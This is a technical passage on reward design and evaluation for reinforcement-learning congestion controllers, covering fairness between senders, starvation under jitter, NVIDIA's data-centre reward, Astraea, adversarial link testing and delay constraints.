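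## Sharing a link with other senders

When several senders share a queue, each one's throughput depends on its share of the packets in flight, so a sender can take capacity from the others by raising its window. An RTT penalty weakens the incentive to do this, but it can also leave a sender with almost no throughput when its competitors slow down only after a loss.

### A game between two senders

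Suppose two senders with the same base RTT share the example link. Once their windows add up to 100 packets or more, the link is full. Each sender's throughput is then its share of the total window times 2,000 packets per second, and both have an RTT equal to the total window divided by that rate. The table also gives each sender's reward under Aurora's formula, assuming no losses.

| Windows (packets) | Throughputs (packets/s) | RTT of both (ms) | Aurora's rewards |
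|---|---|---|---|
| 50 and 50 | 1,000 and 1,000 | 50 | 9,950 and 9,950 |
| 150 and 50 | 1,500 and 500 | 100 | 14,900 and 4,900 |
| 150 and 150 | 1,000 and 1,000 | 150 | 9,850 and 9,850 |
| 250 and 250 | 1,000 and 1,000 | 250 | 9,750 and 9,750 |

If the first sender raises its window from 50 packets to 150, it gains 500 packets per second and the second sender loses the same amount. The second can recover its half of the link by also raising its window to 150, but then either sender can gain by going higher. When both windows reach 250 packets, the buffer is full, and both senders have their original throughput with five times the original RTT.

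The two senders are in a prisoner's dilemma. Both would be better off if they both returned to a window of 50, but if only one cut its window from 250 to 50, that sender's throughput would fall to 333 packets per second.

### The harm that a sender's own RTT leaves out

When the first sender goes from 50 to 150 packets, its own RTT rises by 50 ms, which subtracts 50 points from its reward. The second sender has the same extra delay and also loses half its throughput, so its reward falls by 5,050 points. The first sender's penalty is therefore about 1% of the harm it does to the second.

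A larger latency coefficient can stop the senders from competing to enlarge their windows. When both windows are at 50, one more packet raises its sender's throughput by 10 packets per second, worth 100 points, and adds half a millisecond of delay. The gain and the penalty balance at a coefficient of 200,000, which is 200 times Aurora's. With more senders, the break-even coefficient rises towards 400,000.

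A heavy delay penalty doesn't guarantee equal shares, though. Suppose the coefficient is 400,000, the queue is empty, and two senders have windows of 10 and 90 packets, so one has nine times the other's throughput. If the smaller sender added a packet, its reward would rise by 180 points for throughput but fall by 200 for delay, so it stays at 10. If the larger sender shrank its window, it would lose throughput without reducing the 50 ms RTT, so it stays at 90.

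If the reward follows power instead, a sender's best window equals the sum of the other senders' windows, provided the others together have at least 50 packets in flight. With two senders, each does best to match the other, so windows of 50 packets each are stable, but so are windows of 250 each. With three, each does best to match the other two combined, so the windows grow until the buffer overflows.

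An agent learns to respond to other senders only if it trains with them. Aurora trained alone, so its behaviour on a shared link is a side effect of what it learned on an empty one. *Towards Fair and Efficient Learning-based Congestion Control*, the paper on Astraea, ran several Aurora senders on an 80-megabit-per-second link with a base RTT of 60 ms and a buffer of eight BDPs, and found that Aurora left its competitors no bandwidth. The paper attributes this to Aurora's reward emphasising throughput and ignoring fairness. The reward does favour taking capacity from others, as the table shows, but Aurora had no chance to discover that because it trained without other senders.

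### Competing with loss-based senders

A sender that tries to keep the queue short gets too little of a link it shares with CUBIC. Suppose CUBIC keeps the buffer on the example link full, which adds 200 ms of queuing delay, and the other sender uses FAST with a target of 20 packets in the queue. FAST slows to 20/0.2, or 100 packets per second, which is 5% of the link's capacity, and its packets still wait 200 ms.

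Slowing down doesn't keep the queue short when the other sender uses CUBIC, because CUBIC keeps growing its window until the buffer is full again. The RTT penalty is then the same at any sending rate, so an agent trained alongside CUBIC with a reward like Aurora's would do best to compete for throughput. An agent trained alone may have learned to slow down when the RTT is high, which helps only if slowing down shortens the queue.

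Vivace avoids the problem by penalising the growth of RTT instead of its level. Dong and colleagues describe the aim as "care about latency when your rate selection makes a difference". They reason that when many CUBIC senders keep the buffer almost always full, RTT is high but steady, so its gradient is close to zero whatever sending rate Vivace tries. The latency term then disappears, and Vivace chooses its rate based on throughput and loss alone.

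The drawback is that Vivace no longer acts to keep the queue short. On the example link, its packets would have an RTT of about 250 ms, like the other senders' packets. Vivace keeps its share of the capacity, which is enough for a download, but the delay would still disrupt a video call.

With only a few CUBIC senders, the RTT gradient isn't always close to zero. A single CUBIC sender on the example link raises RTT by 75 ms between losses. If this takes less than 7.5 seconds, the average slope exceeds 0.01, the threshold of Vivace's noise filter. Vivace multiplies the gradient by its own sending rate, so at that slope each extra megabit per second adds at least 9 points to its penalty and less than 1 to its throughput reward. Vivace therefore slows down, even though CUBIC is causing the rise in RTT.

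Tests by Dong and colleagues fit this account. They ran one Vivace sender against a growing number of CUBIC senders on a link with a 30 ms RTT, adding capacity and buffer space with each new sender. Vivace got less throughput than a CUBIC sender when there were few of them, but came closer to an equal share than the other newer controllers tested when there were many. BBR behaved as if all the CUBIC senders were a single competitor, so its advantage over each grew in proportion to their number, up to about 16 senders. *A Control-Theoretic Perspective on BBR/CUBIC Congestion-Control Competition* cites findings that BBR takes too much bandwidth from loss-based senders when buffers are small and too little when they are large.

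A latency term in the reward doesn't guarantee that a sender will yield. The Astraea paper reports a similar test on a 100-megabit-per-second link with a buffer of one BDP. Aurora and BBR had 10 to 60 times the throughput of the average CUBIC sender, while Vivace again had less than CUBIC. Astraea, which tolerates more delay when its own throughput is low, stayed much closer to an equal share than Aurora or BBR.

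### Jaffe's result on power

Selfish senders can end up with a full buffer, and no local rule can lead them all to the operating point that maximises the power of the whole network. *Flow Control Power is Nondecentralizable* (Jaffe, 1981) proves this for links that behave like M/M/1 queues and senders that each decide for themselves. It also proves that local decisions can't optimise any other objective based only on the users' throughputs and the average delay. For a restricted class of these algorithms, even coming close to maximum power is impossible.

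ICIR's *Global Optimization with End-to-End Congestion Control*, a reading list maintained by Sally Floyd and Jeonghoon Mo, explains that this is because senders can't tell different networks apart. Suppose a sender with a window of 50 measures 500 packets per second and an RTT of 100 ms. It may be sharing the example link with a sender that has a window of 150, or it may be alone on a link that carries 500 packets per second, with a base RTT of 50 ms and 25 packets in the queue. Halving its window would clear the slower link's queue without reducing throughput, but on the shared link it would cut the sender's throughput to 286 packets per second and leave most of the queue in place.

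Training doesn't remove this limit, because it improves the rule without giving the sender more information. But Jaffe's result concerns rules that must be optimal on every network of a general kind, so a sender can still do well on a narrower range of networks or pursue a different goal. According to *A Delay Based Approach for Congestion Avoidance in Interconnected Heterogeneous Computer Networks*, the result was the strongest argument against using power as a goal and led researchers to look for replacements. One replacement is highest when delay is a fixed multiple of its minimum, such as twice the minimum. A sender that knows the minimum can aim for this delay by itself.

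### Starvation from small differences in delay

Senders that all follow the same delay-based rule may share a link unequally. *Starvation in End-to-End Congestion Control* (Arun, Alizadeh and Balakrishnan, 2022) proves that, under certain conditions, for any chosen ratio there is a situation in which one of two identical senders gets more than that many times the other's throughput, however long they run.

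The theorem applies to a sender that meets three conditions when it is alone on a path with constant capacity and no jitter.

- It is deterministic, so the same delays always lead to the same sending rates.
- It eventually uses at least some fixed fraction of the link, which can be as little as 1%.
- Its RTT settles into a bounded range whose width has a limit, δ, that holds for all but very slow links.

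Starvation becomes possible when the path can add more than 2δ of jitter, in different amounts for each flow.

A sender has to infer a wide range of possible rates from a small range of delays. If it keeps four packets in the queue, they take 2 ms to clear on the example link and 0.2 ms on a link ten times as fast, so a 1.8 ms error in the measured delay can change the sender's rate tenfold.

The proof turns this into a construction:

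1. List ever faster links, each many times faster than the last. The list is endless but the delays are bounded, so the sender must settle at nearly the same delay on two of the links, while sending at very different rates.
2. Put two copies of the sender on one link whose capacity is the sum of those two links' capacities.
3. Add jitter to each copy's path so that it measures exactly the delays it would measure alone on its own original link. Because the two sets of delays are so close, the allowed jitter is enough.
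4. Each copy then sends as it would have sent alone, so one gets many times the throughput of the other, and neither measures anything that would make it change.

Arun and colleagues also produced large imbalances with real software on an emulated link of 120 megabits per second.

| Sender | Difference between the two flows | Slower flow (megabits/s) | Faster flow (megabits/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
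| Copa | One packet of one flow has an RTT of 59 ms instead of 60 | 8.8 | 95 |
| BBR | Base RTTs of 40 and 80 ms | 8.3 | 107 |
| Vivace | One flow's ACKs arrive only at multiples of 60 ms | 9.9 | 99.4 |
| Allegro (loss-based) | 2% random loss on one flow | 10.3 | 99.1 |

The Copa result is the most worrying because a 1 ms error in a single measurement caused it. The Vivace test needed jitter as long as the base RTT, which Arun and colleagues attribute to emulator noise that affected both flows. All four ratios are around ten to one, so the experiments show severe unfairness in practice, but the claim that the unfairness has no limit rests on the proof.

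Loss-based senders shared the link more evenly. When one of two flows received its ACKs in groups of four, the other flow got 2.7 times as much throughput with Reno, an older form of TCP, and 3.2 times as much with CUBIC. The large swings in these senders' congestion windows give the slower flow repeated chances to catch up.

A trained policy could meet the theorem's conditions, because it is deterministic without exploration noise and a delay penalty encourages it to settle at a short, steady queue. Arun and colleagues expect the result to hold for randomised senders as well. But the proof relies on arbitrarily fast links, and a policy trained on a limited range of link speeds may use links outside that range inefficiently. In that case the theorem would not apply, although differences in jitter can still cause large imbalances within the range.

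Arun and colleagues suggest several ways out, each with a cost:

- **Let the queue swing.** The variation in delay has to be at least half the jitter. With 10 ms of jitter, that means a swing of at least 5 ms, or 10 packets on the example link. They think this may prevent starvation but haven't proved that it does.
- **Limit the range of speeds.** With 10 ms of jitter, up to 100 ms of queuing delay and a tolerated imbalance of two to one, a rule like Copa's can cover only about a fivefold range of rates. A rule in which the rate halves with every extra 10 ms of delay covers about a thousandfold range.
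- **Get help from routers.** Explicit congestion marks are a clearer signal than delay. In a later article, Arun (2022), in *Congestion control algorithms are not fair*, also discusses fair queuing, in which the router itself divides capacity among the flows, but it is expensive to deploy.

Under either of the first two remedies, a designer has to accept a longer or less steady queue. Arun and colleagues also proved that a deterministic sender whose RTT never exceeds the size of the jitter can leave a link almost unused. A reward that penalises every millisecond of queuing delay therefore pushes an agent towards the conditions in which starvation occurs, and leaving some of the delay unpenalised may help.

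Later work treats the congestion signal itself as a design choice. In *Contracts*, Agarwal, Arun and Seshan (2025) call the relation between the signal and a sender's fair share a contract. In Reno's contract, for example, the fair share is inversely proportional to the square root of the loss rate. They show that the choice of contract determines how a controller trades off fairness, robustness to noise, congestion and the range of link speeds it can handle.

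In *FRCC*, the same team (Agarwal, Arun and Seshan, 2026) then built a controller around a different contract, in which the congestion signal conveys only the number of flows and each sender estimates the link's capacity separately. An error in the signal therefore distorts the flow count rather than the whole rate. FRCC is the first controller with a proven limit on unfairness under jitter, and its Linux version shared links fairly in tests where leading controllers starved some flows. FRCC is hand-written, but a designer could give a trained agent the same two estimates as inputs.

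### NVIDIA's reward for data centres

Tessler and colleagues, mostly at the chip maker NVIDIA, designed a reward that has equal sharing built into its optimum:

reward = −(target − (RTT / base RTT) × √rate)².

The reward is never positive. It reaches its maximum of zero when RTT inflation (the ratio of RTT to base RTT) times the square root of the sender's rate equals the target, a constant that all senders share. If every sender has a reward of zero, none can gain by changing its rate, so senders have no reason to race each other as in the two-sender game. If their RTT inflation is also the same, their rates must be equal.

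Suppose each rate is a fraction of the example link's capacity and the target is 1. With windows of 150 and 50 packets, RTT is 100 ms and inflation is 2. The first sender's product is 2 × √0.75, or 1.73, so it should slow down. The second's is 2 × √0.25, or 1, so it should hold its rate. As the first sender slows, inflation falls and the second can speed up. The windows even out at about 71 packets each, with an RTT of 71 ms.

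A short queue remains, and it grows with the number of senders. With n senders, RTT inflation at the optimum is the target times √n, so four senders on the example link would have an RTT of 100 ms. Tessler and colleagues chose the square root because, with bursty traffic, RTT inflation grows roughly as √n even when every flow sends at its ideal rate.

Equal inflation is a reasonable assumption within a data centre, where base RTTs are similar and tiny, but it fails on the Internet. Suppose flows with base RTTs of 50 and 100 ms share a queue that adds 50 ms. Their RTTs inflate by factors of 2 and 1.5, so at the optimum the flow on the longer path gets 1.8 times the other's rate. That ratio approaches four as the queue grows.

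Tessler and colleagues trained their agent in a simulator with two, four and eight flows sending to one receiver, then tested it with up to 8,192 flows. They measured fairness as the slowest flow's rate divided by the fastest's. DCQCN, which responds to marks from switches, and Swift, which responds to delay, are hand-written data-centre controllers.

| Flows | Link use, NVIDIA's agent (%) | Queuing delay, NVIDIA's agent (µs) | Fairness, NVIDIA's agent (%) | Fairness, DCQCN (%) | Fairness, Swift (%) |
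|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 92 | 8 | 95 | 56 | 94 |
| 1,024 | 90 | 15 | 70 | 50 | 96 |
| 4,096 | 91 | 26 | 44 | 65 | 85 |
| 8,192 | 92 | 42 | 29 | 64 | failed (heavy packet loss) |

The agent kept the link busy with a thousand times as many flows as it had trained with, but its fairness didn't hold up as well. With 8,192 flows, DCQCN had both more equal shares and a shorter queuing delay, at 12 microseconds. The fairness measure is harsh for so many flows, since a single slow one can ruin the score, but DCQCN was scored the same way. The proof describes where the rates should settle if every sender reaches its optimum, but doesn't guarantee that a trained agent will get there.

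On real network cards, the agent took about 400 microseconds per decision, compared with about 1 microsecond for the hand-written controllers. With 2,000 flows, it used 72% of the link, while DCQCN used 78% and Swift used 83%.

Fuhrer, Shpigelman and colleagues (2022), in *Implementing Reinforcement Learning Datacenter Congestion Control in NVIDIA NICs*, cut decision time to 0.9 microseconds by training a small set of decision trees to imitate the neural network. They also changed the reward by subtracting a tolerance, β, from the inflation. Without β, a low target leaves the link partly idle when there are few senders. On the example link, a lone sender with a target of 0.5 would maximize its reward by using a quarter of the capacity. With their β of 1.5, it would fill the link, but with 100 packets in the queue.

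When many senders shared one receiver on a cluster of 64 computers, the new version had slightly lower useful throughput than DCQCN but far lower latency. With 4,096 flows, it lost 2.8 packets per flow, compared with 9.1 for Swift and 25.7 for DCQCN. These live tests didn't measure how equally the flows shared the link, so they don't settle the fairness question from the simulations.

### Jain's index and Astraea's fairness term

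Researchers more often measure fairness with Jain's index. For n flows with throughputs x₁ to xₙ, it is

J = (x₁ + … + xₙ)² / (n × (x₁² + … + xₙ²)).

It equals 1 when all flows have the same throughput and 1/n when one flow has all the throughput. Astraea's training instead uses the standard deviation of the flows' throughputs divided by their total. The table compares the measures for two flows on the example link.

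| Throughputs (packets/s) | Jain's index | Slowest / fastest | Astraea's fairness penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 and 1,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1,100 and 900 | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.05 |
| 1,200 and 800 | 0.96 | 0.67 | 0.10 |
| 1,500 and 500 | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| 2,000 and 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |

Jain's index barely changes when the shares are nearly equal, so an agent trained on it would gain little reward for removing the remaining imbalance. Astraea's penalty is proportional to the gap between two flows, even when the gap is small. None of the three measures includes delay, so two flows with windows of 250 each get the same score as two flows with windows of 50 each.

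Astraea trains two to five senders together on an emulated link. They all receive the same reward, which is total throughput minus penalties for loss, average latency above a margin, unequal shares and unsteady throughput. The unsteadiness penalty divides the standard deviation of each flow's throughput over recent intervals by that flow's average, then averages the results across flows. Senders have no incentive to race for capacity under this shared reward, because taking it from another sender doesn't increase the total. But the total is also the same whether two flows split the capacity equally or one takes all of it, so the fairness penalty is needed to favor equal shares. The simulator supplies the other flows' throughputs during training, and afterwards each sender uses only its own measurements.

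In tests with three flows that started 40 seconds apart on a 100-megabit-per-second link, Astraea averaged a Jain's index of 0.991. After a flow joined or left, the shares settled in 0.4 seconds on average, compared with 1.5 seconds for Orca and 3.4 for Vivace. The index stayed above 0.95 across links of 20 to 200 megabits per second and base RTTs of 30 to 200 ms, a wider range than in training. It also stayed high with 50 flows. Mazilu and colleagues later found that Astraea lost its fairness on unfamiliar networks, so its designers' tests may overstate how fair it is.

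The trained policy appears to have learned a rule much like NVIDIA's. At any given delay, a sender with low throughput is more likely to raise its sending rate than one with high throughput. Since both senders' packets wait in the same queue, capacity moves from the faster sender to the slower one until their throughputs are equal.

It is harder to say which part of the training produced this. Astraea's fairness index stayed high when the weight of the fairness penalty was varied between 0.05 and 0.35, so the exact weight isn't critical. Separating the effect of the penalty from that of training the senders together would require a run with the weight at zero.

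### Fair-Aurora

A cheaper approach is to adjust an agent that was designed to run alone. Mbrice and Liu tried this in Fair-Aurora, a course project from May 2026. Besides raising the loss coefficient, they tested a version with two extra inputs (an estimate of the number of competitors and the sender's share of capacity) and four versions with a fairness penalty:

penalty = λ × (throughput − estimated capacity / number of flows), or zero if that is negative.

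Each test had two senders, and the first ran alone for 50 steps before the second joined. The table gives averages over 50 episodes.

| Senders | Jain's index | Modified sender (megabits/s) | Unmodified sender (megabits/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two unmodified Auroras | 0.901 | – | – |
| Fairness penalty, λ = 0.5 | 0.806 | 2.6 | 0.9 |
| Fairness penalty, λ = 1 | 0.854 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| Fairness penalty, λ = 2 | 0.876 | 2.3 | 1.3 |
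| Fairness penalty, λ = 5 | 0.638 | 3.1 | 0.4 |
| Extra inputs | 0.863 | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| Loss coefficient 4,000 | 0.820 | 2.5 | 1.1 |
| Loss coefficient 8,000 | 0.873 | 1.3 | 2.2 |
| Loss coefficient 16,000 | 0.832 | 1.1 | 2.4 |

The sender trained with the strongest fairness penalty shared the link least fairly, taking almost eight times as much as its competitor. Mbrice and Liu suggest that it learned to speed up while it was alone on the link and then kept its large share, but they didn't test this.

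No pairing with a modified agent scored above the 0.901 of two unmodified ones. But the comparison is uneven, because the first row pairs two identical agents and every other row pairs a modified agent with an unmodified one. Two copies of a modified agent might share the link better than a mixed pair or two unmodified agents. Each version also had only one training run.

The penalty may be part of the problem. According to Mbrice and Liu, a sender estimates capacity by multiplying its sending rate by its sending ratio. In a steady state without losses, the ratio is 1, so the estimate equals the sender's own rate. On the example link with one competitor, a sender transmitting 500 packets per second would calculate its fair share as 250 and be penalized, although its true fair share is 1,000.

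Two unmodified Aurora senders shared a link far more evenly in Mbrice and Liu's tests than in the Astraea paper. Mbrice and Liu attribute this to training with up to 5% random loss, which may have taught their version to back off quickly. Their links and simulator also differed, so the two results don't contradict each other, but they show that Aurora's reward alone determines little about how evenly senders share.

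When sharing a link with CUBIC, the unmodified Aurora got 9.5 times CUBIC's throughput. The version with λ = 2, the best of the fairness penalties in the first test, got 13 times. Raising the loss coefficient to 8,000 reduced the ratio to 5.2. Mbrice and Liu also measured harm, the fraction of its solo throughput that CUBIC lost when sharing the link. Harm averaged 24% with the unmodified Aurora, 33% with the fairness penalty and 12% with the higher loss coefficient. Losing only 24% at a ratio of 9.5 implies that CUBIC left much of these links unused even when it was alone, so much of the throughput gap was capacity it wouldn't have used anyway.

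## Testing a trained controller

A high reward doesn't show that the reward function is sound, so a reviewer needs measurements that don't depend on it. The best place to take them is a test network, where the reviewer sets the capacity, base RTT and buffer size and so knows how well a good controller could do.

### Two numbers instead of one score

The results should give utilisation (the share of the link's capacity in use) and the 95th percentile of queuing delay separately, because a combined score doesn't show which of the two is bad. On the example link, windows of 50 and 200 packets both have a power of 0.5, but the smaller window leaves half the link idle, while the larger one fills the link and adds 50 ms of delay.

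The reward can also rise during training while the controller's behaviour gets worse. In *C3*, an early paper on the controller now called Canopy, Yang, Saxena and colleagues (2024) trained Orca and checked how well it followed two rules: don't enlarge the window while queuing delay is high, and don't shrink it while the delay is low. As training went on, Orca earned more reward but followed the rules less well.

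Low delay alone doesn't show that a controller works well either. *A Reinforcement Learning Framework for Application-Specific TCP Congestion-Control* (Xing and Shahzad, 2025) compares five senders in simulations of three network layouts. CUBIC had the lowest latency on two of them, but it also had the lowest throughput, so its packets rarely had to queue.

To calculate queuing delay, the reviewer should subtract the base RTT set on the test network from each measured RTT, because the controller's own minimum RTT may be wrong. A low percentile is worth reporting along with the 95th, which is the same for a buffer that is always full and one that is full a tenth of the time and empty otherwise. On the example link, the 5th percentile would be 200 ms in the first case and zero in the second.

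### Changing only the buffer

The most informative test varies the buffer size and holds everything else fixed. If delay grows with the buffer while throughput stays the same, the sender is keeping a standing queue. The table gives the queuing delay that three senders would cause on the example link while keeping it fully used.

| Buffer (packets) | Sender that fills any buffer (ms) | Sender that queues up to 200 packets (ms) | Sender that queues 10 packets (ms) |
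|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 50 | 5 |
| 400 | 200 | 100 | 5 |
| 800 | 400 | 100 | 5 |

A reviewer who tested only the two larger buffers would see no change in delay for the sender that queues 200 packets, and might pass it. The amount of delay therefore matters, as well as whether it changes with buffer size.

Tests with small buffers check for the opposite fault, a sender that needs a long queue to keep the link busy. With a 20-packet buffer on the example link, CUBIC would reach a window of 120 packets, lose one and cut the window to 84, which leaves 16% of the link idle until the window recovers.

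Mazilu and colleagues tested controllers with buffers of 0.2, 1 and 4 bandwidth-delay products. With four flows on a 100-megabit-per-second link, CUBIC filled the buffer at every size. Among the trained controllers, Sage added the least latency in the two larger buffers and Orca the most, although Orca's reward penalises delay. They suggest that Orca added so much latency because it sends aggressively and tolerates random loss.

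Yang and colleagues trained Orca and Canopy with buffers of two BDPs and tested them with buffers of one and five BDPs. Canopy's 95th-percentile delay was 7 to 38% lower than Orca's with the small buffer and 29 to 78% lower with the large one. Canopy also used 7.5% less of the capacity than Orca on recorded links with large buffers. But on similar traces with two BDPs of buffer, *CCLab* measured a higher 95th-percentile delay for Canopy (45.5 ms) than for Orca (12.5 ms). *CCLab* may have tested a version of Canopy trained to resist noise instead of one trained for low delay. Results for one trained network may not hold for another with the same name.

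### Leaving the training range

Next, the reviewer should vary capacity, base RTT, jitter and competing traffic one at a time, first within the training range and then beyond it.

In one test by Mazilu and colleagues, a single flow ran for 300 seconds. Every ten seconds, the capacity jumped to a random value between 1 and 100 megabits per second, and the base RTT to one between 20 and 200 ms. Over 50 runs, CUBIC did best, with BBR close behind. Astraea got less than half the possible throughput, and Sage got the least. Orca's sending rate collapsed when the base RTT rose sharply. Astraea, Sage and Orca had all been trained without changes in base RTT.

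A second test kept the base RTT at 100 ms and varied capacity and random loss instead. The trained controllers did slightly better than in the first test, while CUBIC and BBR did much worse. This suggests that changes in base RTT caused much of the trouble in the first test, but determining whether they did would require a run that varies only capacity.

To test the effect of jitter, Yang and colleagues added random errors of up to 5% to the queuing delay that the controllers received. Orca lost up to 18% of its utilisation, while a version of Canopy trained for robustness lost at most 2%.

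With competing traffic, the result can depend on which flow starts first and on the buffer size, so a test that uses only one combination can miss other outcomes. With one BDP of buffer, Orca took most of the bandwidth from CUBIC when Orca started first. When CUBIC started first, the two settled at equal shares, probably because Orca never measured the link with an empty queue. With four BDPs of buffer and CUBIC starting first, Orca got almost no bandwidth.

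The test network can also make a controller look better than it is. Mazilu and colleagues found that the router used fair queuing in the published settings for Astraea's tests. They think this explains why Astraea shared links less evenly in their own tests. They also warn against tests in which a flow may never encounter congestion. In their experiments, they turned off hardware features that bundle packets and add delay. They ran most experiments five times because a trained controller can behave differently from run to run.

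### From symptom to fault

A bad test result may come from the reward, the measurements or the training. A quick way to narrow down the cause is to replace the agent with a fixed window of one BDP on a steady link and calculate the reward with the same code. If the fixed window scores clearly higher than the agent did, the reward is higher for the right behaviour and the agent failed to learn it. If the agent scored at least as high as the fixed window, the reward or its measurements are at fault.

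| Symptom | Likely fault | Deciding check |
|---|---|---|
| Delay grows with the buffer while throughput stays flat | No delay term, a negligible weight, or a count of packets per RTT | Compare the total rewards for one BDP and for a full buffer, added up as in training |
| Delay is well above zero at every buffer size | A wide free margin, or a penalty only on RTT growth | Shorten the queue by hand and see whether the reward rises |
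| The queue is long only when the flow joins behind other traffic | Recorded minimum RTT too high | Supply the true base RTT and repeat |
| Throughput collapses when the base RTT rises | Recorded minimum RTT too low | Reset the minimum at the moment of the change and repeat |
| Throughput falls under jitter although the queue is empty | Noise in the delay measurement | Supply the true queuing delay and repeat |
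| A steady link stays partly idle | Too large a penalty, or failed training | Compare the agent's reward with that of a one-BDP window |
| Queues are short on slow links and long on fast ones | Throughput and delay in unscaled units | Calculate the penalty as a share of the throughput reward at each speed |
| The sender gets almost no throughput beside CUBIC | A penalty for delay that the sender can't reduce | Repeat with 0.2 BDPs of buffer, where CUBIC can add little delay |
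| The sender measures little delay but the router's log shows a queue | A false minimum, or a statistic that misses bursts | Recalculate the reward from the log |

### An adversary that controls the link

Hand-picked tests find only the failures that a reviewer thinks to look for. *CCLab*, from May 2026, leaves the search to a trained adversary.

The first adversary received the negative of the reward that Orca and Canopy share, and could alter the minimum RTT that a controller received by up to 50%. It could lower the controller's reward by idling the link or by lengthening the queue. It mainly lengthened the queue for Orca and Canopy, but it cut utilisation for BBR and Vegas, whose queues also got shorter. A sender that gives up throughput normally gets a shorter queue, so the results couldn't show which controller the adversary had harmed most.

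The revised adversary, the one in the minimum-RTT tests, tries only to reduce utilisation. Delay becomes a constraint, which rules out a simple trade of throughput for a shorter queue. At each step, the adversary's reward is

−utilisation − (α if queuing delay is below τ, otherwise 0).

Here τ is the controller's average queuing delay without an adversary, and α is a fixed penalty that applies only if both the latest delay and a short running average are below τ. The penalty doesn't enforce the constraint perfectly, and in the minimum-RTT tests the average delays of Orca and Vegas still ended slightly below τ.

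In its bandwidth tests, *CCLab* lets the adversary set the link's capacity at each step, between 1 and 96 megabits per second, rather than alter the controller's inputs. Without further limits, the adversary switched between the two extremes, which would defeat almost any sender. The experimenters therefore capped the average change per step at 48 megabits per second over a sliding window. This limit is still loose, because capacities drawn uniformly at random from the same range would change by only about 32 megabits per second per step on average.

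They trained one adversary against each of six controllers, kept each adversary's most damaging trace, and ran all six controllers on every trace. For comparison, they used ten random traces under the same limits. The table includes TCP Illinois, which responds to loss and delay, and TCP LP, a low-priority sender for background transfers.

| Controller | Utilisation, random traces (%) | Queuing delay, random traces (ms) | Utilisation, trace made against it (%) | Queuing delay, trace made against it (ms) | Lowest utilisation on any trace (%) |
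|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orca | 95.6 | 12.7 | 85.5 | 61.5 | 83.5 |
| Canopy | 89.7 | 17.1 | 82.7 | 17.8 | 82.7 |
| CUBIC | 94.5 | 12.3 | 86.8 | 43.9 | 75.7 |
| Vegas | 65.2 | 2.2 | 48.4 | 7.5 | 48.4 |
| Illinois | 98.7 | 15.4 | 83.6 | 20.8 | 80.3 |
| LP | 85.6 | 6.8 | 75.4 | 10.3 | 56.0 |

*CCLab* concludes that the learned controllers are more robust because their utilisation fell by at most 7 and 12 percentage points, compared with 17 to 30 for the others. This holds for utilisation but not for delay. Canopy and Orca had average queuing delays of 79 and 72 ms on the trace made against CUBIC, compared with 44 ms for CUBIC and 17 ms for Vegas. The constraint sets only a minimum for delay, so a controller can look robust by keeping a long queue.

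Four of the six controllers did worst on a trace made against a different controller, so the traces from their own adversaries weren't their worst case. A reviewer should run every trace on every controller and assume that conditions worse than those tested exist.

*AdvNet* (Ahmed, Sentosa and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar search that also varies latency and buffer size. It scores each network by the gap between the controller and a reference, such as the available capacity or another controller's throughput. Without a reference, the search could choose a network that loses every packet. The highest-scoring trace tended to score lower when rerun, because picking the maximum favours lucky runs, so the method uses the last tenth of the search time to retest the best 25 candidates. It found networks on which the first version of BBR had more than five times the throughput of the third.

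### Retraining on the hard cases

Traces that expose a weakness can also serve as training data. *CCLab* continued training an already trained Orca with the same reward, choosing an adversarial trace one time in five.

| Test traces | Utilisation before (%) | Utilisation after (%) | Queuing delay before (ms) | Queuing delay after (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 85.49 | 91.66 | 61.54 | 57.83 |
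| Random | 95.58 | 94.65 | 12.65 | 12.86 |
| Synthetic | 94.11 | 95.12 | 14.18 | 21.03 |
| Recorded from real links | 83.21 | 83.89 | 29.41 | 30.09 |

Utilisation and delay both improved on the adversarial trace. On the synthetic traces, utilisation rose by one percentage point but delay rose by almost half, which measuring utilisation alone would have missed.

The gain may not be reliable. When training used adversarial traces one time in ten, utilisation on the adversarial trace fell to 80.1%. At one time in two, utilisation on the random traces fell to 69.6%. In the same comparison, the one-in-five version reached 90.8% on the random traces, compared with 94.65% in the main results. With swings this large, a reviewer would want several training runs and a test on adversarial traces that the agent hasn't trained on.

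### A limit on delay instead of a weight

A designer can also use a constraint in the controller's own reward. A designer who can't say how much throughput to trade for 10 ms less delay may still know that average queuing delay should stay below 20 ms. Training then maximises throughput subject to that limit, and the limit means the same thing on a slow link as on a fast one.

The usual method is a Lagrange multiplier, a weight that training adjusts by itself. *Goal-Oriented Bundle Management and Flow Control for Deep-Space Communications via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses one to train a relay for space data. With a single constraint, the policy maximises

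return − λ × (cost − limit),

while a separate update sets λ. For a congestion controller, the return would be throughput and the cost would be average queuing delay. When delay exceeds the limit, λ rises. When delay is below the limit, λ falls, but never below zero. The reward is still a weighted sum, but the designer chooses the limit and training finds the weight.

*Fast Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient Wireless Communications* (2010) gives the theorem behind this for a sender that saves power under a delay limit. Solving the constrained problem is equivalent to solving the weighted one and finding the right multiplier. However, *From Information Freshness to Semantics of Information and Goal-oriented Communications* (2025) notes that a solution to the weighted problem isn't always the best solution to the original one.

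The difficulty arises on the link that alternates between 1,000 and 3,000 packets per second. Suppose the limit on average queuing delay is 25 ms. The best fixed window is 100 packets, which delivers 1,500 packets per second. But with a linear delay penalty, the sender again prefers a window of 150 when the weight λ is below a break-even value and 50 when it is above. With throughput in packets per second and delay in seconds, that value is 20,000 (a tenth of the earlier figure, because Aurora's reward multiplies throughput by 10). λ would hover around it while the window jumped between 50 and 150. If the sender spent half its time at each, its average throughput and delay would be the same as with a steady window of 100. It would meet the limit, yet its packets would wait 100 ms in half of the slow phases. A designer who wants to prevent such long waits should limit a high percentile of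 delay instead of the average.

Some delay limits are also impossible to meet. If CUBIC keeps 200 ms of queue on a shared link, no sending rate can meet a 20 ms limit, and λ keeps rising until the agent sends almost nothing. An upper bound on λ prevents this. A fixed penalty like *CCLab*'s also avoids the growing weight, but it is the same at 21 ms as at 200 ms, so a sender that can't get below the limit gains nothing by shortening its queue.

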